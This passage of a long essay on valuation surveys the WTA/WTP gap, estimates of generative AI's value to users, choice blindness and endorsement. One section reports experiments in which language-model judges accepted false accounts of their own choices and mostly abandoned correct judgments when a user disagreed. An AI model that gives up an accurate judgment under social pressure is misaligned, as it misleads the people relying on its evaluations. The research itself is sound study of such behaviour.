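The small gap arises because each extra dollar matters slightly less the more dollars a person has. A buyer gives up dollars from an income of $3,000, while a seller adds dollars to it, so the seller needs slightly more dollars to match the same amount of utility. With this formula, WTA divided by WTP is e^a, where a is the utility the good adds. WTA would be double WTP only if the person would pay half their income for the assistant.

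Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up can be large when the good has few substitutes. Many economists had long thought that the choice of question hardly mattered. Nobody can pay more than they have, but there is no limit to what they might ask for something that money can't replace. For example, if the utility of income is −1/income instead of ln(income), extra money helps less and less and can never lift this part of utility above zero. If the good adds 1/6,000 to utility, someone with an income of $3,000 would pay $1,000 for it and ask $3,000 to give it up. With the logarithm, someone with the same income who would pay $1,000 would ask only $1,500. If the utility of income is −1/income and the good adds 1/3,000, they would pay $1,500, and no sum would be enough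 to make them give it up.

Some experiments fit this prediction. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, let people trade repeatedly and found that the two measures converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, which are easy to replace, but not for a reduction in health risk, which is hard to replace. However, *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that having a substitute available narrowed the gap without closing it, so something besides substitution seems to be involved.

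### Mugs for sale

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. They gave university mugs to half the students in a class and let the other half buy them. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students who valued them more, but each of the four rounds produced only one to four trades. The students had first traded tokens to which the researchers had assigned cash values, and those markets worked much as theory predicts, so a general reluctance to trade can't explain the result.

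In a later experiment, the median seller asked $7.12 for a mug and the median buyer offered $2.87 (figures also cited in Charles-Cadogan, 2026, *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*). A third group, the *choosers*, did not own a mug and did not have to pay for one. They said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash, and their median was $3.12. Choosers and sellers would all go home with either a mug or money. The only difference was that the sellers already had the mug, and they asked more than twice as much.

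People tend to demand more to give something up (their willingness to accept, or WTA) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). Economists call this the *endowment effect*. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) covered 45 studies and found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average. The ratio was highest for goods that people don't normally buy and sell, such as clean air, lower for ordinary goods, and lowest for lottery tickets and other forms of money. It was about the same whether the payments were real or hypothetical. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt combined 338 estimates from 76 studies and found a ratio of about 3.3.

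The two reviews' results are closer than they seem, because the reviews used different averages. Horowitz and McConnell's figure is an ordinary mean, which a few huge ratios can pull up. Tunçel and Hammitt used a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of those ratios. If three studies found ratios of 1, 2 and 32, the ordinary mean would be 11.7 and the geometric mean would be 4.

### Why sellers ask for more

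Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attributed the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) to loss aversion. Let G be what a mug is worth as a gain, and λ the weight people give to losses relative to gains. A chooser, who decides between receiving a mug and receiving money, loses nothing and values the mug at G. A seller loses a mug and asks for λG. A buyer who feels the payment as a loss offers only G/λ. If λ is 2.25, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, WTA should be about five times WTP.

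The mug medians fit only half of this account. Sellers asked 2.3 times as much as choosers, which is close to 2.25. But choosers valued the mug at only 1.1 times what buyers offered, so buyers apparently didn't feel the payment as much of a loss. This is plausible, since people carry money to spend it. Charles-Cadogan separately objects that a fixed λ doesn't explain why the gap would shrink as transactions become larger or more familiar. He proposes a model in which the weight on losses depends on the size of the gains and losses.

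Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that many participants misunderstood the task. Experimenters often use a procedure in which a seller names a minimum price and a random draw then determines the offer. The seller gets the full offer if it is at least the minimum, and otherwise keeps the mug. The best strategy is to name one's true minimum, because asking for more doesn't raise the offer and can only prevent worthwhile sales. In everyday bargaining, however, people often get a better deal by starting high when selling and low when buying. Participants who did the same in the laboratory would produce a gap between selling and buying prices even if they valued the mug the same in both roles.

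Plott and Zeiler (2005) explained the procedure to participants in detail, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Sellers then asked no more for mugs than buyers offered. Misunderstanding is common. When parents were given a version of the procedure in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), only 49.9% correctly answered a comprehension question with three options.

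In a 2011 reply, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden pointed out that the paid practice had consisted of buying and selling lottery tickets, and that sellers in those rounds had asked for more than buyers offered. When they repeated the experiment, they also found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for the tickets. Plott and Zeiler answered that they had designed the lottery rounds for training, so the data couldn't provide a fair test. But it is hard to see why training that corrected a misunderstanding about mugs would not also correct it for lotteries. Besides correcting mistakes, the training may have led participants to think of the mug as something to trade rather than as a possession, because they had just practised naming prices.

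Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested the loss-aversion account on a far larger scale. In four surveys with a total of 4,000 American adults, each person gave both a buying and a selling price for the same two lottery tickets, one of which offered an even chance of about $10 or nothing. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. But only 58% of people asked for more than they offered, while 12% gave the same price both times and 30% offered more than they asked.

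If loss aversion caused the gap, people who disliked losses more should have had larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured aversion to losses in gambles in three ways and found no such pattern, except possibly among people with the highest scores on a reasoning test. They also describe one German study, using a physical object, that found a link and another that did not.

They also found that the two prices were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1 between a person's WTA and WTP. Careless answering doesn't explain this, because people who asked a high price for one ticket tended to ask a high price for the other, and their offers were similarly consistent. Students and people with high reasoning scores showed a modest positive correlation, but it was only 0.32 even for the top 5%.

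If willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are unrelated, researchers have a harder problem than a fixed gap would give them, because the two questions identify different people as valuing something most. If everyone's WTA were three times their WTP, researchers could use either measure to identify those people and could easily convert one into the other. The two measures may still be related for goods that some people use all day and others hardly touch, since heavy use should raise both prices.

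One theory that allows for all this is that people are unsure what a thing is worth and act cautiously. Suppose a traveller thinks that getting rid of the booking error in plan B is worth between $20 and $50, but can't be more precise. A cautious traveller won't pay more than $20, in case it is worth only that much, and won't accept less than $50 to live with the error, in case it is worth that much. This gap involves no loss aversion. It is as wide as the traveller's uncertainty, which fits the idea of a constructed preference. Pietro Ortoleva, one of the economists who developed this theory, also co-wrote the lottery study, which shows that the theory is compatible with the data but doesn't test it directly against its rivals.

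### A dollar or fifty-nine

Sunstein found a much larger gap when he asked Americans about Facebook. In *Valuing Facebook*, he asked one group of users how much they would pay for a month's access, and another how much someone would have to pay them to stop using it for a month. The median answers were $1 and $59.

Standard theory can't explain a gap like this. With an income of $3,000 and the logarithmic formula, someone who would pay $1 for a good should accept a small fraction of a cent more than $1 to give it up. A lack of substitutes can't explain the gap either. It can make WTA large, but a person who would suffer badly without Facebook should also be prepared to pay more than a dollar to keep it.

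Sunstein suggests that some people gave a low WTP in protest, because they had always used the site for free and were now asked to imagine paying for it. The high WTA may also be a protest, against being told to stop. If so, both numbers reflect what people think of the proposed deal rather than how much good Facebook does them. Sunstein also considers whether social media are "wasting time goods", on which people spend hours but which they don't think are worth much when they reflect.

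Answers can also depend on whether the offer is real. In *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Lee (2023) offered people various sums to avoid Facebook for a week. The median amount they would accept was $4.94 when the offers were imaginary, and $15.61 when participants knew that the researcher might carry out some of their choices by deactivating their accounts and checking that they stayed away. People may ask for less when they don't actually have to give anything up, but the real offers also involved the nuisance of being monitored. Another group answered imaginary questions after reading why such answers tend to go wrong, with a bonus for answers that scored as truthful. Their median was $11.58, and it rose to $15.00 when Lee asked a similar group to imagine the monitoring as well. About $4 of the real figure was therefore apparently compensation for being monitored.

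Imaginary offers may not always make people undervalue things. In the same paper, 61.3% of people said they would give $5 to children with cancer when the choice was hypothetical, but 29.7% gave it when the money was real.

### What generative AI is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, economists at Stanford and elsewhere, applied the selling question to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, asking each person whether they would give up all AI tools "for one month starting tomorrow morning" in exchange for a hypothetical payment. The amount was chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, so nobody had to name a price.

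To estimate WTA from these yes-or-no answers, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the share of people who accepted each offer. In a simplified notation, the share who refuse an offer of p dollars is

1 / (1 + (p/M)^β)

where M is the median WTA and β determines how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. The mean is the area under this curve. Someone who wants $80 refuses every offer below $80, so they add 80 to the area, and dividing by the number of people gives the average. Because no one received an offer above $500, the researchers stopped the curve there.

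The mean value per user rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27.) Multiplying the mean by about 115 million adult users and by twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. In a later wave, reported on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total was $183 billion in July 2026. It rose because the number of users grew, even though the value per user fell slightly.

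Using the median lowers the total for March 2026 to about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure. The median-based total roughly quadrupled from $4 billion in 2025, while the published total rose by about half.

In principle, the mean is the right average for estimating a total. If nine users would each want $10 and a tenth would want $1,000, the group would want $1,090, which is ten times the mean of $109. Ten times the median would be only $100. But the mean depends mostly on the people who value AI most, and the survey provides the least information about them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. A curve with β of about 0.41 reproduces both the published median and the published mean, so it can give a rough estimate of what would have happened with a different cap.

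| How the value per user is calculated (March 2026) | Per user per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with values capped at $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| Mean, with values capped at $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Mean, with values capped at $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| Median | $11.40 | $16 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, and a higher one would indeed raise the total. But with β below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises, so the average user's WTA would be infinite without a cap, and there is no natural place to set one. The infinite result only shows that the curve can't be right for very large sums, but the $172 billion still depends partly on the choice of cap.

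The median describes a typical user better. Half of the users would apparently give up every AI tool for a month for less than the price of a film ticket. After adjusting for other differences, the median value was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. If Lee's results for Facebook also applied to AI tools, real offers would produce higher figures than these hypothetical ones.

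### What people would pay for the same tools

Economists usually define a user's gain from a product, the *consumer surplus*, as the most they would pay for it minus what they do pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the same definition but measures the surplus by the least people would accept to give the product up (WTA), arguing that they also save its price, so the compensation they ask for equals the surplus. This holds if people value a thing equally whether buying it or giving it up. Much of the evidence on mugs, lottery tickets and Facebook suggests that they don't, so it matters what users would pay to keep their AI tools. The available figures each measure something slightly different.

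Bursztyn and colleagues asked American parents to value a three-month premium subscription to an AI chatbot, worth $60, for their teenage child. One participant in a hundred would receive either the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on their answer and a random draw. The researchers call the result willingness to pay, but the parents were like the choosers in the mug experiment because they weren't spending their own money or giving up something they had.

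The parents' valuations rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers in their state who used AI. An increase from 20% to 80% raised them by about $11, or more than 60%, so they must have started below about $18 and ended below about $29. That is at most $6 to $10 a month for a plan that costs $20. But most of these families could use a free version anyway, so the parents were valuing only what the paid plan added.

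Their answers also show that a price can reflect something other than benefit. Some parents read that students who had used AI without restrictions later did worse on a reasoning test. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but barely changed what they would pay, even though it raised the share who would prefer that no student used AI from 44% to 57%. Many parents apparently wanted the subscription so that their child wouldn't fall behind classmates who had one. The same concern could raise WTA. A worker might demand $200 to give up AI for a month while colleagues keep it, yet be happy for everyone to lose it at once.

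*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected hypothetical bids for whole assistants. In the study, 530 returning participants from the PRISM dataset talked to four unnamed models at the same time. They then rated and ranked the models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10. Bids for a model trained on the participant's own earlier ratings were $0.43 a week (a little under $2 a month) higher than bids for the ordinary model it was based on.

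This study is a rare test of whether people favour the same outcome when they bid money as when they give ratings. Within a conversation topic, participants gave their highest bid and highest rating to the same model 72.3% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Ratings agreed with participants' own rankings to a similar extent (68.8%), so asking about money didn't lead to many more reversals than asking for a ranking did. However, participants answered these questions one after another, with all four conversations in view, and may have tried to be consistent. Measures of their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only 30 to 39% of the time.

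What people actually pay is a lower limit on what they would be willing to pay. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2026 survey, 25.5% of users had a paid subscription, including those whose employers paid. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College in the United States, 11.4% of the students who used AI paid for it, at a time when a typical premium plan cost $20 a month. The other students thought a premium plan wasn't worth the money, or couldn't afford it. Their decision not to pay doesn't show what they would pay if the free versions disappeared.

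The availability of substitutes also affects these answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying users of ChatGPT how they would react to a 25% price rise. Only 43.5% said they would keep their plan, but most of the rest said they would downgrade or move to a competitor, and 14.5% of all respondents said they would stop using AI tools altogether. People may be willing to pay very little for a particular assistant but still care a good deal about having one at all. The PRISM-X bids concern the value of a particular assistant, while the Stanford survey concerns the value of having any, so the difference between $2 and $124.50 does not measure the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept.

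Valuations based on WTP can also be large. Lee asked people to pick the best and worst options from short lists that included both losing an AI-powered service and losing a sum of money, such as $10. From these choices, he estimated the implied WTP for twelve services, including fraud alerts from credit card companies. The total was about $189 billion a year in the United States. For a direct comparison on chatbots, researchers could ask a random half of a sample the Stanford question and ask the other half what they would pay to keep all AI tools for a month.

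### Who is entitled to what

Suppose the traveller would pay $20 to have the booking error in plan B corrected, but would want $50 to put up with it. Correcting it takes a member of staff an hour, which costs $35. The correction is worth making if we value it at the $50 the traveller would accept (WTA), but not if we value it at the $20 they would pay (WTP).

Economists usually choose between the two questions by asking what the person is entitled to. If the assistant made the error, the traveller had a right to a correct booking, so the question is how much compensation would make up for not getting one. If the airline made the error and the assistant has no duty to deal with it, fixing it is an extra service, so the question is what the traveller would pay for it. The traveller may feel the same about the error in both cases, but the starting point for measurement differs because it depends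 on what the traveller is entitled to under the law, a contract or ordinary fairness.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because their respondents already had access to AI tools. But having access isn't quite the same as being entitled to it. Companies currently choose to offer free access to chatbots, and could withdraw it or start charging. Someone who thinks users have no claim to free access could argue that WTP is the proper measure of what they gain. The case for WTA is stronger for people who have come to rely on the tools. A programmer who has reorganised their work around an assistant would have to change it back, and may have lost some old habits. Giving up the assistant now is a different change from starting to use it, so part of the gap between what they would accept now and what they would have paid at the start may not be an inconsistency.

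Environmental economists have argued about this for decades, with large sums at stake. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked American households what they would pay for a programme to prevent another such spill. The median was about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion across some 90 million households. Like the smaller figure for AI, this total was based on the median, which the researchers considered the cautious choice. If willingness to accept (WTA) had been 3.3 times willingness to pay, the average ratio Tunçel and Hammitt found, the total would have been more than $9 billion.

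In 1993 a panel of economists advising the US government, led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, recommended that such surveys ask about willingness to pay (WTP) because it is the more conservative measure. There are also practical arguments for WTP. People are used to deciding whether to pay a given price, but have little practice at setting a price for the loss of a coastline. Their income limits what they can sensibly offer, but they can demand any amount or refuse to name one.

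The main objection to using willingness to pay (WTP) for losses is that it measures the wrong thing. If the public has a right to a clean coast, asking what people would pay to protect it treats them as customers for something that is already theirs. WTP is also usually lower than what people would accept as compensation, so it understates the damage to those who suffer it. Using the lower figure guards against overcharging polluters, but a regulator who relied on it would approve too many harmful projects and order too little compensation.

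This objection seems right to me where the entitlement is clear. But even when WTA is the right quantity to measure, a survey can measure it badly if respondents are protesting, bargaining or guessing. The panel's advice makes more sense as a response to that measurement problem than as a claim about who owns the coast.

Both measures also give more weight to the preferences of richer people. In the logarithmic example, someone with an income of $1,000 who gets the same benefit from the assistant would pay $19.80 for it and accept $20.20 to go without it, about a third of the amounts for someone with $3,000. An assistant that used either amount to decide which of these two people to help first would favour the richer one.

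Entitlements can also change while the outcome stays the same. A company could give people an assistant free for a month and then ask how much they would accept to give it up. If users behave like the mug owners, they will name a higher figure than they would have offered to pay for it a month earlier, even if the assistant did nothing for them in the meantime. A company that reported the higher figure as the value of the assistant's help would be counting the effect of ownership as a benefit.

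## Endorsing a choice after it has been made

People who own a mug ask more for it than others would pay, and people may likewise think better of a plan because they believe they picked it. "Do you stand by your choice of plan B?" presupposes that the traveller made a choice and invites them to justify it, whereas "How good was plan B?" is only about the plan. Saying no to the first question means admitting a mistake or blaming the assistant, so it is usually easier to say yes.

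Answers to the two questions can reasonably differ. A traveller can stand by a sensible decision that turned out badly, or give a trip 8 out of 10 and still regret taking it because it used up the money for a friend's wedding. An endorsement report can therefore provide information that a satisfaction report doesn't, but people may also endorse things they have no real opinion about.

### The easy yes

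*Acquiescence bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Survey researchers measure it by giving some people a statement and others its opposite. Without the bias, the share who agree that plan B was the right choice should equal the share who disagree that it was the wrong one.

In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) ran this test with claims about American politics, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. On one online survey platform, 2,193 people accepted the claims 11.7 percentage points more often when they could do so by agreeing with a statement than when they had to disagree with its opposite. On a higher-quality panel of 3,036 people, the gap was 4.9 points. If acquiescence bias raises agreement with a statement and its opposite equally, the error in a single version is half the gap, or about 2.5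 points on the better panel.

On the first platform, people who said they had postgraduate degrees seemed the most inclined to agree, but the better panel didn't show this pattern. Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom passed the attention checks. Some of people's apparent tendency to agree may therefore come from respondents who aren't reading the questions.

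These figures may not apply to a traveller judging their own trip. The traveller knows more about it than most people know about papal endorsements, but may also want to be polite to whoever arranged it. Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both statements and asking which is more likely to be true. For the trip, that would mean asking "Would you now choose plan A or plan B?" instead of "Was plan B the right choice?" The traveller then can't answer with a simple yes, but still knows which plan they supposedly chose.

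### Defending a choice one did not make

People's belief that they made a choice can strongly affect whether they endorse it, even when the belief is false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the faces, with a card showing the other face hidden behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with a sleeve. The participant picked up a picture of the face they had just rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen it.

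Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they later said they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. *Choice blindness* is this failure of people to notice that they are explaining a choice they did not make.

Participants explained the false choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the real ones. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had been handed. Others gave reasons that applied only to the face they had originally chosen, such as one who cited the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. These people had evidently kept some trace of their original choice but did not object to the swap.

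Many people might not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When people folded back the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

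The participants then read out and explained their answers. They corrected 47% of the reversed answers, but 69% of participants left at least one uncorrected. Reversed answers were corrected more often when opinions were strong, but 31% of those at the ends of the scale still went uncorrected. However, the experimenter summed up each false position in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". This made yes the easy answer, so acquiescence may have contributed.

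Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested whether altering people's survey answers could affect how they intended to vote. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, they secretly altered 113 people's answers to 12 policy questions, changing an average of 6.8 per person so that the total favoured the coalition that person opposed. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a false total as their own. Their voting intentions then moved towards that total by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 in a group whose answers the researchers had not altered.

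According to the published summary, 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The 48% also includes the 10% of participants who switched coalitions, the 19% who became undecided and the 6% who stopped being undecided.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used similar methods before Argentina's 2015 presidential election but did not find the same effect on voting. The 56 people they interviewed missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who had favoured a candidate switched. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants let 55% of altered answers stand. Afterwards, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance.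 Some interviewees said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. People can evidently accept a false record of their views on a few policies without changing how they intend to vote.

### What a false choice leaves behind

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces and explained some of their choices. For some pairs, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, so people were asked to explain choosing the face they had rejected. People then chose again from the same pairs, with no swaps. They picked their original choice again 93.3% of the time after an ordinary choice but only 56.6% after a swap. The experimenters had chosen at random which pairs to swap, so the swaps very probably caused this difference.

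Consistency was lowest (43.8%) when people hadn't noticed the swap. This figure is harder to interpret, because someone who barely prefers one face may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently next time.

The swaps also affected satisfaction reports. People normally rated the face they had chosen 1.49 points above the other on a ten-point scale, but after a swap they rated their original choice 0.35 points below the other. A mistaken belief about what one chose can therefore influence both ratings and endorsements, so a rating isn't an independent check on an endorsement.

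*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) looked for effects a week later. The researchers asked 140 people for their views on Swedish policies, using a tablet that moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers. When they answered the questions again, their new responses were on the false side for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted. By comparison, 12% of the unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint.

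This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people may have accepted altered answers mainly where their views were unsettled. Including the answers they corrected avoids this problem. With those included, the alterations moved later ratings by 12.8 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale within minutes, and by about 4.6 millimetres after a week.

Half the participants were asked to give reasons for their supposed views, while the others only read them out. When participants accepted the answers, those who gave reasons shifted about 10 millimetres further, and the pattern held in a second experiment with 232 people. An assistant that asks the traveller to explain why plan B was right may therefore strengthen the approval it is meant to measure.

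Such effects don't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied preferences for faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. According to Strandberg and colleagues, they found a change soon after the swap but no change a week later.

### Perhaps they noticed

People who say nothing when their choice is swapped may still have noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened more at unmentioned swaps than at pictures they had really chosen. Several said they had assumed they'd pressed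 the wrong key, or that the false pictures were part of the experiment.

Hindsight can't account for most of the result, because 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before hearing about the trick. The others could have worked out afterwards that a picture had been swapped if they remembered explaining one they disliked. The design may have made noticing easier, since participants saw eight swaps in thirty trials and had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking. Johansson and colleagues had used only three swaps and convincing sleight of hand.

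Noticing the swap and saying nothing doesn't easily explain why people later chose the swapped face themselves, unless they were trying to look consistent. But the possibility that people do this makes it doubtful that most who keep quiet have lost track of what they wanted. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), a study that swapped people's choices about investments and pensions, 62% of the explanations from people who didn't object still fitted their original preferences, while 20% implied a real change in preference.

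The traveller's "yes, I stand by plan B" can be misleading whether or not they noticed that the assistant booked the wrong plan. A traveller who noticed needs an easy way to object, while one who didn't needs an accurate record of what they originally chose.

### Annotators and AI judges

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this experiment with the annotation of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. Four times per person, Wu asked for the reasons behind a choice but showed the rejected answer and said it was the one the person had selected. Participants couldn't see the other answer or use a label such as A or B to notice the swap.

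Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The participant then saw instead an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people gave suggest that fewer were truly blind to the swap than the 91% implies.

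| Reasons given on the 200 swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the answer shown in its place | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly drew on the wrong answer. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described them afterwards. AI models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

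Participants also had little at stake and were reading unfamiliar text. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, and accepting the other answer in a close call is a smaller change of mind than defending a moral view one opposes. The study's 50 participants were too few to show how rates differ between kinds of annotator.

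More importantly, the swap came after the annotator had made a choice. Ordinary annotation records that choice, often without asking for reasons. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of labels, or any other share, are wrong. It does suggest that asking annotators to confirm or explain a recorded label would be a poor way to find errors.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of annotators. Wu asked fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, to choose between answers and explain why, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models could still read their first reply. When that reply gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. Even then,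 six models detected nearly every false claim.

Pressure swayed the models much more often than misinformation did. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but called the other one much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A judge can therefore abandon its choice as soon as someone disagrees, even when it has an accurate record of that choice.

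### Half the signal, nearly the same accuracy

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected labels in some of about 160,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models on the pairs. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved with 16.3% of labels wrong in a small model's training data and 32.6% in a larger model's. Accuracy, or how often a model scored the preferred answer higher, barely changed at first. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

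The logistic function used to train reward models helps explain the difference. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. The model should then learn a score gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. If 20% of the labels are swapped, the better answer appears to win

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the time, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. It has more than halved, but the better answer still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged for this pair.

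A smaller gap may thus be an appropriate loss of confidence and do no harm. But Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong. It disappeared when half of them were wrong, because labels swapped at random half the time contain no information. Even then, the reward model gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think that the system was improving.

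The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The AI judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak, so any resulting errors might be concentrated in the small-gap pairs, where they do the most damage. But Wu did not measure how often such errors enter real training data.

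### Happy either way

Even a sincere endorsement of a choice one actually made may not show that it was better than the alternative. Sunstein and Thaler have proposed judging attempts to influence people's choices by whether they make the choosers better off "as judged by themselves". They apply this standard to *defaults*, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, give two reasons for the standard: it respects people's own judgments, and people are in a unique position to know whether their choices have made them better off. But they argue that the standard gives no single answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

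Suppose an electricity company puts new customers on a renewable tariff unless they opt out, and most of them approve a year later. If the same customers would also have approved of a cheaper, ordinary tariff after a year on it, then either default would pass the test of later approval.

This is the problem of *double endorsement*. A person would stand by A after getting A and by B after getting B. For the trip, there are four possibilities:

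| | After B, stands by B | After B, would rather have had A |
|---|---|---|
| **After A, stands by A** | No winner | A is better |
| **After A, would rather have had B** | B is better | No winner |

An assistant that books plan B for a traveller learns only what the traveller thinks after taking B. If the traveller endorses B, they might have regretted plan A, or they might have endorsed it just as readily. If they come home wishing they had taken A, that is a reason to think B was the wrong choice. But their endorsement of B is much less useful for showing that the assistant picked the better of two acceptable plans.

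The philosopher L. A. Paul is best known for her work on transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time is one example. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully know what it will be like, and may come to care about different things after having one. The same person might be glad to be a parent after having a child, or glad to be childless after deciding against it. Either judgment may be sincere and well informed about the life the person actually has.

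Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has proposed that people facing such choices should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose the traveller now rates plan A 7 and plan B 5, but would rate A 8 after taking it and B 9 after taking that. Leaving out past selves, and giving the later self a weight of w and the present self the rest, the values are

A: 7(1 − w) + 8w = 7 + w

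B: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

Plan B is better if w is more than two-thirds, and plan A is better if it is less, but the traveller's endorsements don't determine what the weight w should be. The ratings must also be on a common scale to be averaged, which is doubtful if the traveller's standards have changed.

A short holiday rarely changes anyone so deeply, but it can still produce double endorsement. After plan A, the traveller may have enjoyed the slow afternoons and think seven sights would have been exhausting. After plan B, they may treasure the seventh sight and laugh about the booking error. In either case, they know the trip they took from experience and the other only from a list.

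### Looking for a tiebreaker

One way to avoid the problem is to ask before the outcome, when the traveller has not yet grown attached to either plan. This works fairly well if they have travelled enough to know how they feel about long days and booking errors, but badly for the choices that interest Paul, where the person lacks the experience needed to judge. An earlier verdict also isn't automatically better. If the traveller expected to hate museums and then loved one, prioritising their earlier answer would mean ignoring something they had learned.

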